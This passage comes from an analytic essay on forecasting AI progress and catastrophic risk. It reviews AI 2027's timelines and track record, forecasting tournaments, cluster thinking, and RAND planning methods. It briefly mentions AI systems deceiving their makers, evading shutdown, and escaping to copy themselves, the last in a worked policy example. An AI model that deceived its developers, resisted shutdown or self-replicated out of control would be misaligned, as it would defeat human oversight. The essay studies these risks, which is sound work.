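A physicist writing as titotal made this objection in a June 2025 critique. He argued that the forecasters had no good evidence for the accelerating curve and that it fitted METR's past data badly when extended backwards. Several other curves fitted the same data but gave very different dates. He also read the simulation's code and found that it didn't use the curve that the written account described fitting to past RE-Bench scores. It used the forecasters' own estimate of the date instead.

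Eli Lifland, who had done much of the work on the timelines, accepted some of the errors and corrected them. He defended the accelerating curve by arguing that a system able to do any task people can do, however long, would have an infinite horizon. If such a system ever arrives, the horizon must at some point grow faster than any steady doubling. He also thought that going from one-month to two-month tasks probably takes fewer new skills than going from one-day to two-day tasks.

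This shows that the curve must bend if such systems are coming, but it doesn't show that the curve was already bending in 2025 or that each doubling takes 10 per cent less time than the one before. Those two claims were judgements, and titotal was right that the simulation made them look more like measurements.

Titotal's larger complaint was that people were making life decisions based on a poor model. Lifland answered that people who carry on as if AI will progress slowly are also relying on a forecast, usually an unwritten one. He is right, and this is a reason to take short timelines seriously, but it doesn't support any particular date. At the end of 2025, the group released a new model that put the full automation of coding about three years later than the old one had.

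### How AI 2027 has done so far

AI 2027 contains some checkable predictions. It forecast that AI agents would score 85 per cent by mid-2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs. The best systems scored about 75 per cent that August, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 passed 80 per cent in November. AI 2027 also forecast a score of 65 per cent for mid-2025 on OSWorld, a test of ordinary computer use. Opus 4.5 was the first Anthropic system to exceed that score. In both cases, AI 2027 was right about the direction of progress, but its dates were several months too early.

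Kokotajlo and Lifland graded the whole scenario by comparing its predicted pace of progress with the actual pace. They estimated that progress during 2025 ran at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace, so 12 months of predicted progress took about 18 months. They later said it was "more like 75%", and in August 2026 they gave a range of 70 to 90 per cent.

The story's superhuman coder arrives 23 months after publication. At 65 per cent of the story's pace, it would arrive after 35 months, in March 2028. At 70 to 90 per cent, it would arrive between May and December 2027. This arithmetic is rough because it assumes that real progress stays at the same fraction of the story's pace even as the story speeds up.

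The authors graded themselves and chose which predictions to count and how to combine them. They gave themselves less than 100 per cent each time, which most futurists don't do. But choices about what to measure could easily account for the difference between 65 and 90 per cent. An outside group could repeat the exercise, fixing the predictions and weights before looking at the results.

Even a fair score for AI 2027 would mostly reflect its easier predictions. Until early 2027 the scenario largely extends trends that were visible when it was written, so many people who expect no superintelligence could have made similar predictions. World3 has the same problem, because its scenarios stay close together until the turning point. AI 2027's record on benchmarks hardly tests the premises that make it alarming, which are that automated coders will greatly speed up research and that the systems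 they produce will deceive their makers.

### AI as normal technology

In the same month as AI 2027, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published the essay "AI as Normal Technology". They expect AI to transform the economy over decades, as electricity did. They base this on a pattern in how past technologies spread. A new method has to become a useful product, people have to start using it, and then companies and laws have to change around it, which is usually the slowest step.

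Narayanan and Kapoor's best example is electricity. Factory owners at first replaced the steam engine with one big electric motor, and gained little. The large gains came when they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory to suit the flow of work, which meant new buildings and retrained workers. This took about 40 years from the first power stations. Narayanan and Kapoor expect similar delays with AI, especially in work such as medicine, where mistakes are dangerous and regulators want evidence.

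Their principle also applies only when people and organisations outside the AI industry have to change before AI can have large effects. In AI 2027 the decisive events happen inside one company, which builds the technology and is also its keenest user, so the superhuman coder could arrive while hospitals are still deciding what to buy. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that parts of research are slow too, because some knowledge comes only from trying things out in the world, and that people can keep control of what they let AI systems do.

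The early figures can support either side, depending on whether one counts the people who use AI or the hours they spend using it. A survey in August 2024 found that about 40 per cent of American adults had used generative AI, a faster start than the personal computer had. But the same researchers estimated that people used it for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of all working hours, which suggests a much more familiar pace of adoption.

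Fisher and Severini argue that disagreements like this come mostly from different views of how technology has changed societies in the past, and depend much less on technical knowledge. That seems right for the economic forecasts, but whether AI can automate its own research is a more technical question.

In November 2025 the two groups published a joint list of what they agreed on. Both expected AI systems to get top marks soon on most existing benchmarks. Both thought AI would behave like a normal technology until someone builds a system that can do nearly everything people can, and that such a system would not be normal if it came soon. High benchmark scores can't settle their argument, because both groups expected them. Nor can anyone give the essay a score like AI 2027's 65 per cent, because the essay's main claim covers decades and it contains few dated predictions.

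### Panels that expected slower progress

Other forecasters did predict low scores. In 2021 the statistician Jacob Steinhardt funded a contest and ran it through the forecasting company Hypermind. Forecasters could win prize money for accurately estimating the best scores AI systems would reach on benchmarks by the end of June 2022.

| Test | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (problems from school mathematics competitions) | 12.7% | 50.3% |
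| MMLU (multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects) | 57.1% | 67.5% |

The forecasters gave almost no probability to a score on MATH as high as the actual result. But they slightly overestimated progress on a test of image recognition.

The Forecasting Research Institute ran a larger tournament in 2022 with superforecasters, who have an excellent record on short-term questions, and specialists. The superforecasters gave an average probability of 2.3 per cent that an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the AI specialists gave 8.6 per cent. In July 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind announced systems that had reached the gold-medal standard. Across four questions about AI benchmarks, the superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7 per cent to what happened, and the specialists 24.6 per cent.

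This is a fairer test than AI 2027's marks in one respect, because the institute fixed the questions in advance and other people determined the answers. The specialists did better, as they had with nuclear weapons in Tetlock's study. But four questions about what language models can do are nearly as closely linked as five metal prices, so one big improvement in the models was enough to make every forecaster look too cautious.

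Many of the superforecasters had relied on base rates and on how slowly things usually change. This works well for national borders, but it failed here because the companies were rapidly increasing the computing power they used for training. Anyone who wrote down that premise in 2022 and checked it each year would have had good reason to raise their forecast.

The institute found no clear relationship between participants' accuracy on the short-term questions and their views about human extinction, so the short-term results don't show that participants are also underestimating the danger from AI.

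## How can the two approaches be combined?

Neither premise lists nor general principles have a good enough track record to justify relying on either alone. But people who use both have to decide what to do when they conflict. Holden Karnofsky faced this problem when he ran the charity evaluator GiveWell and had to compare vaccinations with research on distant risks. In 2014 he described two ways of handling it in *Sequence thinking vs. cluster thinking*.

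### Sequences and clusters

Someone who uses sequence thinking breaks a decision into questions, makes a best guess on each and accepts the conclusion that follows. Carlsmith's six premises are an example. Someone who uses cluster thinking looks at the decision from several perspectives, notes what each one implies, and gives more weight to the robust ones, whose conclusions would probably survive further study. A list of premises like Carlsmith's can be one of these perspectives, alongside expert opinion, a reference class or a general principle.

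The two approaches differ mainly in how far one uncertain number can affect the result. Karnofsky compares charity A, which vaccinates children, with charity B, which does research that might help people settle space. A sequence thinker estimates how many lives each saves per dollar, then reduces the estimates to account for doubts. Karnofsky's example halves A's estimate twice, leaving a quarter of it. It cuts B's by 95, 75, 80 and 95 per cent in turn, leaving 1/8,000 of it. B still wins if its original estimate was more than 2,000 times A's, which can easily happen when someone counts everyone who might ever live in space. A cluster thinker treats the same calculation as only one point in B's favour, and chooses A because it is the better organisation, experts prefer it and similar charities have done well before.

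Karnofsky thinks cluster thinking leads to better decisions, partly because one bad guess can ruin the conclusion of a sequence. Hanson listed ten conditions for cryonics to be worth buying and gave each a probability between 50 and 80 per cent. If the true probability of one condition were 1 in 100,000, his final figure would be at least 50,000 times too high. Successful forecasting systems usually combine several models, and when one model differs from the rest by a factor of ten billion, the most likely explanation is a coding error. Karnofsky also imagines a drunk person who has reasoned their way to jumping from a height. That person would do better to distrust the whole argument than to adjust each step with the same impaired judgement.

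But Karnofsky also thinks the world needs more sequence thinking, because other people can see and dispute each step, and because a chain of reasoning can lead to a true conclusion that sounds absurd. At GiveWell he used sequence thinking mostly to investigate and cluster thinking to make the final choice.

Limiting the weight of uncertain arguments can lead people to discard the one that matters. In 1933 an adviser who weighed Szilard's reasoning about chain reactions against expert opinion would probably have sided with Rutherford. Karnofsky admits that he at first resisted several ideas he later considered extremely important, including concerns about global catastrophes, because they seemed like naive chains of logic. His remedy is to study such an argument until it deserves more weight, and meanwhile to make small bets on promising ideas that are probably flawed. This works best when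 the study takes few resources and the decision can wait until the uncertainty shrinks. He also gives no rule for how much weight an uncertain argument should get, so two cluster thinkers can consider the same perspectives, reach opposite decisions and have trouble finding out why.

### When the argument itself may be wrong

Cluster thinking can produce a decision without producing a probability. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, offer a formula for people who need one. Let X be an event and A the claim that someone's argument about X is sound. X can happen with A true or with A false, so

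P(X) = P(X and A) + P(X and not A).

The chain rule turns each part into a product:

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

An expert who calculates the chance of a disaster supplies only P(X | A), because the calculation can't fully allow for its own mistakes. Suppose a safety report gives one in a billion. A reader thinks there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the report is flawed, and a 1 per cent chance of disaster if it is. Then

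P(X) = 0.000000001 × 0.999 + 0.01 × 0.001 ≈ 0.00001,

or about one in 100,000, which is 10,000 times the report's figure. Nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw. If the experts refined their calculation and got one in a trillion, the reader's answer would hardly change.

The formula can also lower an estimate. Suppose a list of premises multiplies out to 60 per cent, but a reader gives it only a 30 per cent chance of being sound and would otherwise put the scenario at 5 per cent, perhaps from a reference class. Then

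P(X) = 0.60 × 0.30 + 0.05 × 0.70 = 21.5%.

The result depends mostly on how far the reader trusts the list. It rises to 32.5 per cent at 50 per cent trust, while halving the background estimate lowers it only to about 20 per cent. If the list and the background estimate give the same figure, as Carlsmith's 5 per cent would with a background of 5 per cent, the level of trust makes no difference. The background estimate also needs care because a list can be unsound by leaving out a route to the outcome, in which case the true probability may be higher than the list suggests.

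Serious flaws in published papers are common enough to matter. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between one in 1,000 and one in 100 biomedical papers if every paper got as much scrutiny as those in top journals. In a sample of papers from Nature and the British Medical Journal, about 11 per cent of the statistical results contained errors, largely from rounding and copying.

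An argument can fail in its theory, its model or its calculations. Lord Kelvin estimated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old because nobody yet knew about heat from radioactivity. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test had the right theory, but their model left out a reaction involving lithium-7, and the bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8. In 1999 NASA lost a Mars probe because one piece of software used imperial units and another used metric units.

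Ord and colleagues apply the formula to particle colliders. Some people feared that the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider might create "strange matter" that would convert the whole Earth into more of the same. Physicists put the risk below two in a billion per year of operation, using an argument with about 30 steps. If each step had a one-in-10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be 0.3 per cent, more than a million times the risk they had calculated.

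The safety case had a flaw. It relied partly on the Earth having survived natural collisions in space, but observers can only find themselves on a planet that has survived, however dangerous such collisions are. Max Tegmark and Bostrom pointed this out in 2005, after the collider had run for five years. They corrected the argument using data on when planets form and calculated that the risk was below one in a trillion a year.

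This case supports both halves of the formula. Experts had missed a real flaw for years, but fixing it showed no sign of danger, which suggests that P(X | not A) can also be very low. That probability is the hardest part of the formula to estimate. Ord and colleagues calculate that if people would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths from the Large Hadron Collider, and its safety report had a one-in-10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw must be below 0.15 per cent. They thought nobody could assume such a low figure without a substantive argument. A physicist could reply that most flaws in a safety report have no bearing on whether the machine is dangerous.

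Ord and colleagues argue that the formula doesn't forbid everyday acts like dropping a pencil, even though any argument that they are safe might be flawed. No plausible mechanism connects pencils to the end of the world, so not dropping the pencil seems just as likely to cause it. Better evidence can also reduce the problem. If two independent arguments each have a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, the chance that both are is one in a million. The report on the Large Hadron Collider similarly combined several arguments about black holes. Physicists expect tiny black holes to evaporate. If they don't, they probably can't shed their electric charge, and then natural ones would already have done the damage. If that argument fails too, the dangerous kinds would have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

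The formula also tightens the limit given earlier for principles that rule a scenario out. If someone thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that a law's conditions will fail, and a 10 per cent chance that the scenario it rules out would occur if they did, their estimate for that scenario should be about 4 per cent.

### Two groups that hardly moved

The formula can't settle a dispute between people who start from very different background estimates. In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI. The sceptical group had nine superforecasters and two specialists. The concerned group had 11 specialists recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy and others in the effective altruism movement. Over the next eight weeks, the participants read, argued online and held video calls (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024, *Results from an Adversarial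 Collaboration on AI Risk (FRI)*). The typical sceptic spent 80 hours on this and the typical concerned participant 31.

| Median answer | Sceptical group | Concerned group |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same question, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI outperforms people in over 95% of economically relevant kinds of thinking by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
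| AI causes extinction or other severe harm within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
| Year when AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

The concerned group's estimate fell from 25 to 20 per cent, but not only because of the sceptics' arguments. Three of the six people who lowered their estimates said that politicians and the public had begun to take AI risk more seriously after GPT-4 came out. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the gap between them.

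The sceptics and the concerned group agreed closely that very capable AI was coming but disagreed about how fast things would happen afterwards. The sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the fact that many large mammals died out after humans arrived. The concerned group also gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps, which the sceptics doubted were much use for forecasting. So part of their disagreement about AI was about how to judge scenarios.

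The definition of catastrophe may have widened the gap. It covered extinction and a collapse lasting at least a million years. It did not cover a future in which billions of people live on under the control of machines, which Carlsmith would count as a catastrophe. In a comment on the results, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt said he thought extinction was perhaps five times less likely than an extremely bad outcome.

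The participants also looked for cruxes that would be settled by 2030. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. For a typical pair of opponents, Rosenberg and colleagues expected the answer to shrink the gap from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, about 5 per cent. That is a small gain, but people who disagree this much are unlikely to find one question that would bring them together, because if they knew of one, they would probably disagree less already.

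The institute's 2022 tournament had a similar result. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that four months of discussion, with rewards for persuading people, barely changed either side's views. Scientists who work with their opponents change their minds somewhat more often. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34 per cent of participants said that someone's beliefs had changed, 24 per cent said nobody's had, and 41 per cent said it was complicated. But those scientists could often run an experiment together, which isn't possible for questions about the year 2100.

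### Finding better early questions

The institute also looked for a systematic way to find cruxes. For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 specialists and three superforecasters. They asked each for the probability that AI would reduce the human population below 5,000 before 2100, then for earlier events, at least 10 per cent likely, that would change that estimate a lot. An event could depend on a previous one, so the answers formed a tree. The researchers turned the events into 75 questions with precise rules for deciding the answers.

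A question is informative if learning the answer would, on average, change someone's estimate a lot. Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of a person who puts the risk at 25 per cent and considers an event with a 20 per cent chance. They would lower their estimate to 6.2 per cent if it happened and raise it to 29.7 per cent if it didn't. These average out to the original figure, as they must:

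0.20 × 6.2 + 0.80 × 29.7 = 25.

The average size of the change is about 7.5 percentage points. If the event had only a one-in-1,000 chance, this person would learn almost nothing from finding out that it hadn't happened.

Eight superforecasters then gave forecasts on all 75 questions and estimated how each answer would change their view of the risk. McCaslin and colleagues score each question by how informative it is, as a percentage of what someone would learn from knowing whether AI will cause the extinction. They compared 13 of their questions with ten popular AI questions from two forecasting websites. The best of the 13, about AI causing deaths on a large scale and governments responding badly, scored 6.3 per cent, while none of the popular questions scored above 0.3 per cent. Among questions that will be settled by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative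 as the popular ones.

Only eight people gave ratings, and they had to answer difficult questions quickly. All eight were superforecasters, so the ratings mostly show what would change sceptics' minds. The specialists were more interested in whether researchers could align AI.

It can even be unclear whether an event would raise or lower the risk. One question was about AI systems restricting people's rights on a large scale in some country, for instance by freezing the assets of at least 1 per cent of the population. The specialists thought extinction was more than twice as likely if this happened as if it didn't. A reader objected that such a warning might frighten governments into action and make everyone safer. The Forecasting Research Institute replied that only four to six specialists had answered each question, and that the concerned group in the adversarial collaboration would become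 less worried after a different kind of warning, such as AI killing many people or doing great damage. Forecasters can now give their own estimates on Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024), an online series that includes the four most informative questions.

### Plans that don't need an agreed probability

People can sometimes agree on what to do without agreeing on a probability. One sceptic in the collaboration thought a 1 per cent chance of losing 60 per cent of humanity called for the same policies as a 25 per cent chance, because both were far too high.

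RAND, an American research organisation, developed two methods for planning under this kind of disagreement. James Dewar and colleagues designed assumption-based planning for the US Army around 1990. It starts from an existing plan and has five steps:

1. List the assumptions that the plan relies on.
2. Pick out those that could plausibly fail during the plan's lifetime and would force a change of plan if they did.
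3. Choose signposts, events that would show that one of these assumptions is failing.
4. Take shaping actions, which make the assumption more likely to hold.
5. Take hedging actions, which prepare for its failure.

Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes described the other method, robust decision making, in their 2003 book *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*. Planners test each plan by computer in hundreds or thousands of possible futures. They often measure regret, which is how much worse a plan does in a given future than the best plan for that future. They then look for what the bad futures have in common and revise the plan. RAND tested a Southern California water agency's plan this way and found that the plan did badly mainly when rainfall dropped sharply, climate change reduced imported water and less water soaked into the ground. The managers could then discuss that combination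 instead of trying to agree on a probability for every possible climate.

In this example, with invented costs in billions of dollars, a government is worried about AI systems that escape and copy themselves. It can wait, build full defences now, or set up a small monitoring team that can expand quickly.

| Plan | Cost if escaped systems don't spread | Cost if they spread fast | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
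| Wait | 0 | 100 | 60 |
| Full defences now | 20 | 40 | 20 |
| Small team that can expand | 3 | 55 | 15 |

If the systems spread fast, the small team costs 55 and the best plan costs 40, so the small team's regret is 15. This is its largest possible regret, and it is smaller than the largest regret of either alternative. The small team also has the lowest average cost for anyone who puts the chance of fast spread between about 6 and 53 per cent. Two people who put that chance at 10 and 50 per cent can therefore support the same plan without resolving their disagreement.

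Assumption-based planning shows that the small-team plan relies on the team noticing an outbreak early. If the team notices too late and fast spread costs 90 instead of 55, the plan is the cheapest only for people who put the chance of an outbreak between about 23 and 25 per cent. The government should therefore worry more about how quickly it can detect an outbreak than about the exact probability of one. A signpost would be an escaped system that ran for weeks before anyone noticed. A shaping action would be for developers to keep records of every version, which would help investigators recognise altered copies. A hedge would be agreements with data centres to shut machines down at short notice.

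These methods still require judgement. Someone has to choose the futures and estimate the costs, and adding or removing a plan can change which one has the smallest regret. Very large stakes also bring back the problem with sequence thinking. If fast spread could end humanity, the costs in that column would outweigh all the others, and most people would want to know how likely it was.

### Scenario planning for AI

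AI policy researchers have begun to use related methods. Convergence Analysis, a research group, argues that neither AI experts nor forecasters reliably predict how AI will develop, so strategists should test their plans in several plausible futures. Like GO-Science, planners usually combine several uncertainties, each with a few possible values. Combining them matters because the answer to one uncertainty can change which outcome people prefer for another. Someone who would normally prefer AGI in 20 years to AGI in five might prefer the earlier date if AGI turned out to be easy to align.

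But the number of combinations grows very quickly. Convergence Analysis describes two papers that dealt with this in different ways: a study of European competition law by Hua and Belfield, and a survey of AI risks by Kilian and colleagues. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a think tank in Brussels, took a third approach for its 2025 scenarios.

| Planners | Uncertainties | Combinations | How they reduced them |
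|---|---|---|---|
| Hua and Belfield | 5 | 486 | Examined each uncertainty separately |
| Kilian and colleagues | 14 | 15,116,544 | Used a computer to find four clusters in experts' forecasts |
| CFG | 9, each yes or no | 512 | Discarded some combinations and grouped the rest into about ten |

The first method misses the effects of combinations, and the second is only as reliable as the experts' forecasts. CFG began with 25 uncertainties, kept nine that seemed fairly independent, and asked 20 outside experts to criticise its drafts. CFG's *The future of AI* presents the resulting five scenarios, each with two endings, ranging from a plateau in AI progress to an intelligence explosion.

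The filtering depends on premises that are easy to overlook. CFG excluded every future in which the United States and China race to build AI before AI can automate its own research, because it doubted that governments would treat AI as a security priority until then. Ruling out one such pair of values removes 128 of the 512 combinations. But governments might race earlier because they expect automated research. CFG also left out futures in which powerful open models exist without large-scale misuse, which it considered plausible but less useful to policymakers. The share of scenarios that end badly is therefore not an estimate of how likely a bad ending is, and CFG deliberately gave no probabilities.

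The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Issue Decomposition* describes a way to connect such scenarios to forecasts, proposed by Peter Scoblic and Tetlock. For each scenario, planners write a cluster of questions whose answers will give an early indication of whether it is unfolding. In CFG's plateau scenario, for example, investment dries up and progress has flattened by late 2026. Figures that Cunningham and colleagues collected in 2026 point towards faster progress, so planners should now give that scenario less weight. To tell the remaining scenarios apart, they could watch whether one developer gets a year ahead of its rivals, or whether the American and Chinese governments both launch AI projects worth more than $10 billion.
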